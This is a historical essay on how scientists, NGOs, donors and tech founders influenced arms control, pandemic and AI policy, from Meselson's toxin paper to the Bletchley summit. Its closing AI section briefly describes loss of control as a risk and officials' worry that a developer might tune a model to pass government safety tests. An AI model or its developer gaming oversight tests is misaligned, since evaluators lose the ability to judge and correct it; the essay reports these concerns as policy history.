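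Others had been pushing in the same direction. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick struggled to find an armed service that wanted a biological weapon, partly because planners could not work out how many aircraft an attack would need. Congress was also paying attention, partly because of Meselson, and eight senators wrote to him about the July conference in the two weeks before the announcement. The public was angry about the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and an Army nerve gas test had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah. According to the National Security Archive, the administration urgently needed to answer this criticism, and Meselson was one of the main critics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Meselson had made that argument, but officials could easily have thought of it without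 him.

William Consolazio, an official at the National Science Foundation, thanked Meselson for making the decision possible (Consolazio 1969). Consolazio probably gave Meselson too much credit. The Pentagon had already asked for the review, and Nixon could please his critics by giving up weapons that nobody wanted to buy. Nixon and Kissinger both left the decision out of their memoirs, so the memoirs don't explain what persuaded them.

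### Toxins and tear gas

The clearest sign of Meselson's influence came three months later, in the dispute over toxins. Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism, and Nixon's announcement had not settled whether they counted as biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could make without using organisms, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. According to Meselson, Kissinger recommended Laird's position to Nixon, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird.

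In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" He argued that nerve gas was already better than toxins for almost any military purpose. It acts quickly, and because it penetrates the skin, enemy soldiers have to wear heavy suits, whereas a mask is enough against toxins. He added that keeping toxins would damage the president's credibility, and quoted a *Washington Post* editorial that said of Nixon, "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

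Nixon gave up all toxins in February, going further than Kissinger had advised. Meselson says that on the night of the decision, Kissinger telephoned Doty from Florida, looking for a copy of the paper. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president.

This story is secondhand, and in the interview Meselson misremembers the editorial, replacing typhoid with nerve gas. But Guhin's surviving briefing for a meeting between Kissinger and Meselson on 11 February summarises the paper and repeats the line about typhoid, so the argument had reached Kissinger's office just before the decision. The State Department wanted the same outcome, but Meselson seems to have supplied the reason that Nixon found convincing.

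Meselson had much less success with tear gas. American forces had used about 7,000 tons of CS, a powerful type, in Vietnam, mostly to drive enemy soldiers out of cover or deny them territory. Meselson wanted the United States to accept that the Geneva Protocol banned this. He argued that once armies abandoned the simple rule of "no gas", they would find no equally clear place to draw a line. Kissinger told him that a major decision would have to wait until the war ended. According to Guhin's briefing, current use was about 100 tons a month. The administration planned to tell the Senate that the Protocol did not cover tear gas. The dispute helped delay American ratification until 1975.

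Meselson had the same access and took the same care on tear gas as on germs and toxins. The main difference was that the Army was using tear gas every day. In 1944 and 1945, Bohr and Szilard had likewise asked for concessions that governments at war did not want to make.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision helped turn Britain's proposal for an international ban into the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972. The convention had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

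Soviet cheating did not undermine Meselson's main argument, that the United States lost little by giving up germ weapons because they were useless to a nuclear power. But he had also predicted in the toxins paper that a convincing American renunciation would weaken advocates of such weapons abroad, who could no longer say that the other side was making them, and the advocates in Moscow won anyway.

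Meselson still thinks that a treaty without verification can be useful. A Soviet diplomat told him that when a committee is discussing a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. This may have stopped some governments, but it did not stop the Soviet Union. Later negotiations to add inspections collapsed. Meselson partly blames the American drug industry's trade association, which assumed that its members would object to inspections. After the United States had pulled out of the talks, he asked the head of Merck, who said the company would have welcomed them.

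### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 treaty had left underground nuclear tests legal, and a later agreement limited them to 150 kilotons. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying it needed to test its weapons and could not be sure of catching Soviet cheating. Gorbachev had some reason to appeal directly to Americans. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) recalls that Gorbachev and his advisers saw the American movement for a nuclear weapons freeze as a rising force that might make negotiations possible.

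Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed a practical answer to the objection about cheating. In an interview, Spencer's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, he says he took the idea of a joint project to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986. On 28 May Adrian DeWind signed an agreement for NRDC, and Yevgeny Velikhov, who had influence with Gorbachev, signed for the Academy. Each side would put three seismic stations around the other's main test site. The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to improve estimates of the size of tests, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

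An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake happens when blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. The high-frequency waves that help tell them apart fade quickly with distance, so a nearby station can identify smaller explosions than a distant one can.

Local measurements also help with size. Seismologists use a formula of the form

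m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b have to be found by measurement. The value of a depends heavily on the rock. If b is 0.75 and an analyst's value of a is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A 60-kiloton explosion would then look like one of 150 kilotons, right at the legal limit. This mattered because the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, and many seismologists thought it was misjudging the rock.

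The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement within weeks. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. NRDC raised the money for the American work from foundations and private donors.

### What the stations could not record

The Soviet Union was not testing when the Americans arrived at the test site, so they could record only earthquakes and background noise, which showed how well seismic waves travelled through the rock. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that his instruments would catch any secret explosion. He also admitted that Moscow had not decided whether to let the instruments run if it resumed testing, and thought it might not want Americans to measure the blasts precisely. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their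 instruments during explosions. That September, they and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to give them known signals to measure.

One of the American seismologists was wary from the start. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, he distanced himself from NRDC's politics and said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives other than science, but he still thought the experiments were worth doing. He was probably right on both counts, since Gorbachev wanted to embarrass Reagan into joining his halt to nuclear testing, and American scientists in Kazakhstan were good publicity.

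The administration did not stop the Americans from going, but it was less helpful about the return visit. Velikhov and Cochran expected Soviet scientists in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The State Department at first would allow the trip only if the Soviet scientists watched a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring tests, which used a cable in a hole near the bomb, and they refused. The Soviet stations were to stand on land that the American government did not own, so NRDC needed less official help in Nevada than Velikhov needed in Kazakhstan.

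Khrushchev had refused to allow even one inspection in 1963, so letting Americans operate equipment near the main Soviet test site was a striking change. But the Americans were not inspectors and could go only where their hosts had agreed, and the Soviet military could stop their monitoring whenever it wanted to hide something. Three stations around a known site would also be of little use for detecting a secret test thousands of miles away. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors in a sensitive place when it suited Gorbachev, and that the technical work was feasible.

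The project could not have gone ahead without Gorbachev's government, so Amramina and Pilipenko are only half right to conclude, in their Russian history *Советско-американский проект*, that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban. Both decisions could have followed from Gorbachev's wider policy. In September 1986 his negotiators also accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe, a subject on which NRDC had no influence. Each government measured a test at the other's site in 1988, but American testing continued until 1992.

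### Hammer and the Chernobyl doctors

The Soviet government let in another group of Americans even faster that spring. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, it declined an official American offer of help. Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist in Los Angeles, asked for help from Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental Petroleum, who had done business with Soviet leaders since Lenin's time. Hammer contacted Moscow, and Gale arrived there within a week. More doctors followed, and Hammer helped pay for medical supplies. The American doctors and their Soviet colleagues gave marrow transplants to thirteen patients, of whom only two survived.

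Occidental had a very large fertiliser deal with the Soviet Union, and the mission brought Hammer a well-publicised meeting with Gorbachev. His business interests, like Cyrus Eaton's, would have made him a poor witness to Soviet intentions. But the doctors and the medicine were useful whatever his motives, and nobody in Washington had to trust him. NRDC had no business interests in Moscow, but its task was harder because its results were of little use unless sceptical American officials accepted them.

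### Finding a warhead on a Soviet cruiser

Cochran and Velikhov led a second joint project, as Hughes notes in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, this one on cruise missiles carried by ships. A nuclear cruise missile can look exactly like one with an ordinary explosive warhead, and the American government doubted that anyone could verify a limit on the nuclear ones. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy invited NRDC's physicists aboard the cruiser *Slava*, at anchor off Yalta in the Black Sea, and told them which launcher held a nuclear warhead.

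Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. The Americans measured these with a very pure germanium crystal, which can distinguish energies that are close together. They detected the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 at the launch tube and calculated that they could probably have identified both from four metres away. Their readings did not reveal the warhead's design details, which addressed a common objection to such inspections. Neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such an instrument so close to one of its warheads before.

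*The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Soviet team also found the warhead, using its own neutron detector carried by a helicopter. The Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet nuclear research centre, had developed the system, and the demonstration showed Americans a capability they might otherwise have doubted.

The *Slava* was an easy case because its launcher stood above the deck with no shielding and the crew wanted the physicists to find the warhead. Gamma rays spread out, so even without shielding, a detector 40 metres from a warhead would receive only about a hundredth of what it would at four. A few centimetres of lead would block much of the rest. A positive reading could prove that a warhead was present, but failing to detect one proved little unless inspectors could get close and check for shielding.

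Cochran (1989) accused the American government of opposing the experiment because it feared results that might undermine its position. He wrote that the government had reluctantly agreed, at a summit in December 1987, to joint research on verifying limits on these missiles and had then done nothing. Cochran had led the American team, so he was not a neutral source. But the government also had a reason to be sceptical of the research, which might help to restrict missiles the US Navy wanted to keep.

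The experiment did not produce an inspection system. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles, and the two governments only promised to declare how many nuclear ones they planned to deploy. That September President George H. W. Bush ordered American ships to stop carrying nuclear cruise missiles in peacetime. Gorbachev soon announced a similar step, and neither leader asked for inspectors.

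The *Slava* was later renamed the *Moskva* and has since sunk in the Black Sea. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentioned the experiment while discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up was carrying a warhead. The physicists in 1989 could put their detector on the launch tube, but a satellite in orbit is much harder to reach.

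## 1991–2019: foundations and billionaires pay for nuclear and pandemic security

Three American foundations, Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones, supported NRDC's experiments in checking on Soviet weapons, according to the historian Benjamin Soskis (Soskis (2013), *Nunn-Lugar Report*). As the Soviet Union fell apart, foundations and rich individuals took on more of this work. They paid for studies, scientists' salaries and meetings, and once for the clean-up of a reactor in Yugoslavia, but they seldom carried messages to governments themselves.

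Private money could arrive within weeks because no legislature had to vote on it. Donors could also pay for things that officials thought they could not legally buy, or invite people from a country with which Washington had no diplomatic relations. But donors had far less to spend than governments, so most hoped that a government would eventually take over the cost.

### A Harvard study and a Senate vote

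Carnegie Corporation began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, under its president David Hamburg, a physician. It paid for research and for meetings between American and Soviet scholars. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years for related work. By 1991 a Harvard group led by Ashton Carter, with Carnegie's support, was studying what might happen to the Soviet Union's roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons if the country broke up.

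That autumn Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union and on securing its weapons. The White House gave them little support, many colleagues saw the plan as foreign aid, and on 13 November they withdrew it. Six days later Hamburg brought Carter to brief Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar. Carter stayed behind with three of the senators' aides to draft a new bill, and on 21 November he repeated his briefing for 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. President Bush signed the Nunn–Lugar act on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

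Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) states that the Harvard study led to the law. The timing supports this, because several senators changed sides within two weeks of opposing the earlier plan. But Nunn had also gained a Republican partner and now presented the money as defence rather than aid, and Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, had come to Washington to ask senators for help. In an account published by Russia Matters, Nunn traces the idea partly to meeting Gorbachev after the failed coup of August 1991. He had gone to Moscow from an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest. Carnegie and MacArthur helped pay for the institute's seminars for members of Congress, so their money may have contributed to that trip as well.

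A former colleague of Carter's recalled that Nunn was already looking for a programme and that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch one. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not so fast. This seems a fair estimate of what the foundations achieved, and speed mattered a great deal that winter.

In March 1992 Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine. Their report, held by the National Security Archive, lists Hamburg and Carter among those who went with them. Congress then let the Nunn-Lugar programme pay for housing for retired missile officers, among other things. Carter later ran the programme at the Pentagon. By December 2009, according to Lugar, the government-funded programme had disposed of 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

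### Soros pays the scientists

The financier George Soros announced in December 1992 that he would give $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union. He estimated that this equalled a fifth of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate of the time. He wanted to keep researchers from emigrating, and Western governments also feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell what they knew.

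Open Society Foundations' *Starting to Build a More Open World* puts George Soros's eventual spending at $200 million. His International Science Foundation gave individual grants to more than 30,000 scientists within two years, and about half the money went to longer research projects. A special government order exempted the foundation from taxes and customs duties, an exemption no other foreign foundation had until 1995. Other donors therefore sent aid through it, which saved them $4.5 million, according to the Open Society Archives' *Grant Assistance Program Files*.

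Soros meant his money as a stopgap, but few governments contributed as well. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Will Not Fund Soros Project* reported that Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador in Moscow, had ruled out a U.S. contribution to the foundation. Soros cut the foundation back about three years after starting it. Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* describes the foundation's disappointment that other donors had not made more permanent grants. The Pentagon did match a $5 million gift from Soros to start a smaller research fund in 1995.

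The grants surely helped the scientists who received them, but their effect on security is hard to judge. Nobody knows how many of these scientists would otherwise have left, or where they would have gone. The money also supported basic science, while the greatest worry was about weapons designers. Governments set up a separate centre for weapons designers in Moscow, which opened in 1994.

### Five million dollars for Vinča

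The Vinča Institute, outside Belgrade, had about 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80%, left over from a Soviet-built reactor that had stood idle since 1984. The American government said this was enough for two and a half bombs. Bleek (2003), in *Project Vinca*, thought it was barely enough for one crude bomb of the kind terrorists might build. Terrorists would also have had to extract the uranium from 5,046 small pieces of fuel.

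William Potter, who ran a private research centre on nuclear proliferation, lobbied the Clinton administration for years to remove the uranium. A senior official left a message that Potter "must be smoking something strong" after he suggested adding the issue to the negotiations that ended the Kosovo war.

In January 2001 Nunn, who had left the Senate, and CNN founder Ted Turner set up NTI. Its staff considered dealing with Vinča themselves, until Debra Cagan, a State Department official, told them to keep away because the department had a plan. In July she called again, asking for $5 million and an answer within a week. The Yugoslavs would not give up the fresh fuel without help with more than two tons of decaying spent fuel. Cagan said her department could not pay for that help because the law let it pay only for removing material that could make a weapon. Turner first asked why the government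 couldn't pay, but he accepted her explanation.

Some of Cagan's colleagues disliked involving a private organisation, and the department's negotiators had orders not to discuss its money. In February 2002 they offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel and left Belgrade after two days without an agreement. Laura Holgate of NTI arrived a few days later, promised the $5 million, and secured an agreement in principle. This is unusually direct evidence that private money made a difference, because little else had changed in between. But the Americans had described a package including NTI's money to the Yugoslavs the previous August, so the Yugoslavs may have been holding out for what they had already heard about.

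Washington refused to link the two payments formally, so the Yugoslavs negotiated roughly parallel agreements with the government and with NTI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, agreed to spend NTI's money and add about $2 million. Early on 22 August 2002, 1,200 guards protected the uranium on its way to Belgrade airport, while two decoy convoys took other routes. A plane then flew it to Russia. The State Department, which spent nearly $3 million, called NTI's donation key to the project's success, according to UPI (2002).

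The law probably didn't prevent the government from paying for the spent fuel, although NTI (2002) announced that the government had no authority to do so. State Department officials later told Bleek that money from one of the department's funds could be spent despite any legal restriction. The fund was small, and they hadn't wanted to set a precedent by paying for an environmental clean-up. One official said the government could "absolutely" have done it, but probably not in time. NTI's money therefore sped up the work and spared officials an argument.

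NTI also wanted Congress to give the government clear authority for such deals. That autumn Holgate was astonished to hear senior officials assure congressional staff that they already had the authority and money they needed. The success at Vinča may have made it easier to believe their assurances.

The clean-up cost far more than $5 million. In 2008 the IAEA still needed $25 million for it, according to the UN News article *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*. The last spent fuel left for Russia in December 2010.

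### Buffett's conditional $50 million

Nunn's next project was meant to discourage countries from making their own nuclear fuel. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to about 4%, and bombs use about 90%. By the standard formula for enrichment, reaching 4% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, because there is the most unwanted uranium to remove at the start. A country that enriches uranium for fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and the fear that foreign suppliers might cut it off gives it a respectable reason to build a fuel plant.

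An international fuel reserve would weaken that reason. The idea was old, but no one had paid for it. By Nunn's account in BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*, he phoned the investor Warren Buffett from Vienna in March 2005 and asked for the money. Buffett agreed to give $50 million through NTI if governments contributed another $100 million and the IAEA's board approved the reserve.

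| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | NTI announces the conditional $50 million |
| March 2009 | Governments' pledges pass $100 million |
| December 2010 | The IAEA's board approves the bank |
| August 2015 | The IAEA and Kazakhstan sign an agreement to host it |
| August 2017 | The storage building opens in Kazakhstan |
| October–December 2019 | The fuel arrives |

Soros had committed his money before he asked governments to join in, but Buffett asked first, so governments could see that they would lose his $50 million if they didn't act. Kuwait's promise of $10 million brought the total to about $157 million, including Buffett's share, according to NTI. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan had therefore already promised about $97 million. The condition gave the last donor the most for its money, because Kuwait's $10 million secured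 another $50 million from Buffett.

The condition also protected Buffett from paying for a bank that governments did not want, but it could not make them act quickly. Raising the money took two and a half years, and the rest of the project took more than ten. Some developing countries feared that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants. The IAEA then had to find a site, agree terms with Kazakhstan and arrange transport across Russia and China. In a message to the 2015 signing ceremony, published by NTI, Buffett called himself a patient investor who knew that international agreements took time, but asked that the attendees also be told he was 84.

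NTI's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank* called the board's approval a breakthrough. The bank exists because of Buffett's offer, but it is less clear whether it has stopped any country from enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank had any fuel, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

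### The Iran Project

The United States and Iran had not had diplomatic relations since 1980. In the autumn of 2001, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, and the United Nations Association of the USA, a private group that supports the UN, began planning a Track Two dialogue between the two countries. President George W. Bush called Iran part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, which delayed the first meeting until that December. Most of the meetings were in Stockholm, where a Swedish peace research institute served as neutral host. The Iranians asked the Americans not to bring any Iranian-Americans.

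Slim (2010), in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, counts 14 meetings. They usually began with each country's politics, then turned to Iraq, Afghanistan, terrorism and Iran's nuclear programme. The American team included retired diplomats such as William Luers and Thomas Pickering, the former ambassador who had turned Soros down. The Iranians were mostly academics with good connections to President Mohammad Khatami's government.

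Both teams reported to officials between meetings. The Americans briefed the White House, the State Department and Congress, and the Iranians said their reports reached the office of the Supreme Leader. American officials sometimes raised questions, and the group discussed them and sent back answers. Neither government had given the group a mandate, but the arrangement was close to a back channel. The American organisers also met regularly with Iran's ambassador to the UN, who from 2002 to 2007 was Javad Zarif. Wright describes him in *Diplomatic Exit* (2007) as the highest-ranking Iranian diplomat in the United States.

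At first the Iranians did not want to put anything in writing. In January 2004 one of them proposed a joint paper, and the group finished it in August 2005. It set out each side's position and recommended a framework like the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China had listed their disagreements and agreed to improve relations anyway. American participants discussed the paper with senior State Department officials on 1 September.

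By then it was nearly useless in Tehran, because Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had become president in August and the Iranian participants had lost much of their access. They tried to recruit influential conservatives, but none would take the risk. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that his government was suspending all Track Two talks. The group managed two more meetings, with fewer people.

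Slim was an adviser to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and relied on meeting reports and 11 interviews, many of them with participants. She claims the dialogue had far more influence on American policy discussions than most Track Two efforts. Participants gave her one specific example, saying they had convinced key officials that the Iranian government was not about to collapse. But Slim admits that there were no official negotiations for the dialogue to inform, and that the Iranian team was weaker and less well connected. When the dialogue ended, the two governments were still far from an agreement.

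The contacts became more useful in 2013, when Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani, made Zarif foreign minister. Suzanne DiMaggio, who had organised private meetings with Zarif for a decade, was among the people in New York who got in touch with him soon afterwards, according to the Asia Society's *Meet the Behind-the-Scenes Players in Current US-Iranian Nuclear Negotiations*. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment and accept much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

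Philanthropy Roundtable's *Gestating an Iran Deal* overstates the fund's role when it says that the agreement "grew directly out of" the fund's activity, on which the fund spent $4.3 million. American officials had begun their own secret talks with Iran in Oman before Rouhani's election. The fund was also not the only private host. USIP records that Pugwash brought serving Iranian officials together with former American ones four times in 2008.

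The fund can more plausibly claim to have spread an idea. In 2008 Luers, Pickering and the nuclear expert Jim Walsh argued in *The New York Review of Books* that the United States should accept enrichment in Iran if several governments ran the plants jointly. The 2015 agreement accepted enrichment but left Iran in charge of the plants and relied on limits and inspectors. American negotiators could have come to accept enrichment on their own, since Iran had refused for years to give it up altogether.

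President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. Former American officials who had negotiated it still had access to Zarif, and two of them, Ernest Moniz and Wendy Sherman, met him that year, according to The Washington Times (2021). But the decision was Trump's, and he had campaigned against the agreement. The American participants lost their influence when he was elected, much as the Iranian participants had when Ahmadinejad was elected in 2005. After the withdrawal, critics suspected former officials who met Zarif of advising Tehran to wait for a different American president.

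### Gates warns about a pandemic

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had far more money than any of these foundations and could meet almost any head of government. In a widely watched 2015 talk, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, he said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war. In February 2017 he told the Munich Security Conference that a fast-moving airborne disease could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year. He has said he also raised the danger with Trump, whom he met shortly after the 2016 election.

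Gates got results on problems that his money could help solve. In January 2017 his foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway put $460 million into a new coalition to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Three years later, the coalition was funding vaccines against the new coronavirus within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan.

Most of Gates's other advice was for governments. He wanted them to rehearse for an epidemic as armies rehearse for war, and to keep medical teams ready. Few did enough, and in 2018 the White House dissolved its separate office for global health security. When the pandemic came, many rich countries ran short of masks and tests. Gates later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he felt terrible and wished he had done more to draw attention to the danger.

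Officials had little reason to distrust Gates, since he had no obvious need of money and many experts agreed with him. But he was in a weaker position than Carter had been in 1991. Carter could point to one country that was breaking up that month and ask for $500 million. Gates was warning of a disease that did not yet exist and might not appear for decades. Any politician who prepared for it would have to pay immediately, and only a successor might benefit.

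In October 2019 NTI and Johns Hopkins University published a donor-funded ranking of 195 countries' readiness for epidemics. The average score of 40 out of 100 was a fair warning, but the ranking was wrong about the United States, which came first and went on to have one of the worst COVID-19 death rates of any rich country.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

MacArthur had funded international security work since 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Between 2015 and 2020 it gave just over $100 million to the nuclear field, with the main aim of ending the production of bomb material and reducing stocks. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) explains the theory that progress in certain countries and regions would make the whole world more likely to give up such material. The American withdrawal from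 the Iran agreement set back this plan. Outside evaluators could find no clear path from the foundation's work to its longer-term goals, though they did not assess the nuclear field as a whole.

At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work. It set aside $30 million for a last round of grants, according to *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, and scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023. It estimated that it had been providing about 45% of all philanthropic money for private groups working on nuclear issues.

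*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated that MacArthur's withdrawal would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors such as Longview Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI. NTI had promised the same amount for one reactor site in Yugoslavia, and it is a tiny sum for a defence ministry. But the groups that depended on MacArthur had no claim on public money, and voters and legislatures had no say in the foundation's decision.

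Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, four months before the MacArthur Foundation chose its last nuclear grants. A later evaluation for the foundation acknowledged that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment".

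## Since 2014: founders and donors take AI warnings to their own governments

Most of the people who have taken warnings about artificial intelligence to governments since 2014 are far richer than Leo Szilard, who had to borrow $2,000 for his experiment, or Norman Cousins, who edited a magazine. Many of them build AI systems or own shares in the companies that do. They can easily get appointments with officials, but officials have more reason to ask what they stand to gain.

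Founders and donors have warned mainly of misuse and loss of control. Misuse would include a terrorist using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs and so had their own experts to consult. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who has held several British government posts, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but, until 2023, had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

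### Musk's meeting with Obama

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies. The two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015 (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*).

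Musk repeated the claim in court in April 2026, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). He was suing OpenAI, which he co-founded, over its turn towards profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. The lawyer also suggested that Musk worried most about safety when other people were in charge. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims against the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the dismissal doesn't settle what he said to Obama.

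If Musk did ask for regulation, he didn't get it. In its main report on AI, published in October 2016, the Obama White House concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. If Musk's account is true, he gave up a rare chance to lobby for his own businesses, which makes his warning more believable. But he told the story eight years later, when he was reportedly planning a new AI company and had a reason to look disinterested.

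### Downing Street and Bletchley Park

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". It does not mention the companies asking for a law. They agreed to work with a government taskforce that already had £100 million.

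TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) suggests that Sunak asked most of the questions. After polite talk about the economy, he surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the three men had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known statement of that kind was not made public until 30 May, so either Sunak had heard about it early or the sources mixed up two conversations. He also persuaded each company to let British officials test its new models before release.

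In June Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on safety. The speech is good evidence that the founders' warnings helped him justify his policy, but weaker evidence that they caused it, because he had set up the taskforce a month before the meeting.

The companies had promised "early or priority access" without agreeing what it meant. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could do most of their tests by chatting with the models, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

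They still worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass. So the companies agreed not to keep logs, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. A tester could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on one can probably plan them on the other.

Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. In the weeks before it, Clifford, a private investor, had a temporary mandate to negotiate for Britain as the prime minister's representative. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs that he would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. The summit also produced a declaration on the risks from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and plans for a scientific report chaired by the computer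 scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks.

Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, said that the government needed its own testers because companies should not assess their own work. Both men had worked on the summit and had reason to praise it, but an outside assessment, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, also found that it had moved the world forward on AI safety. Perrigo (2023) was more cautious in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, finding few details about how early access would work. Quartz noted that Britain had no plans for an AI-specific law.

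The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, but it often did not publish its results or disclose whether the companies had acted on them. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that in February the government dropped the institute's broad safety focus in favour of security and signed up Anthropic to help improve public services. But the institute still had access to models in 2026, when, according to CEPA, it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. Within a week the institute warned publicly that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure.

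Britain could not have tested these models without the companies' consent, so the founders did make a difference. They did so more by giving access than by persuading, and they decided how much access to give.

### Three minutes each in the Senate

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, invited all 100 senators to a meeting on 13 September 2023 to hear from technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. More than 60 came, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). An Ars Technica report, *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023), counted 14 chief executives among the 22 guests.

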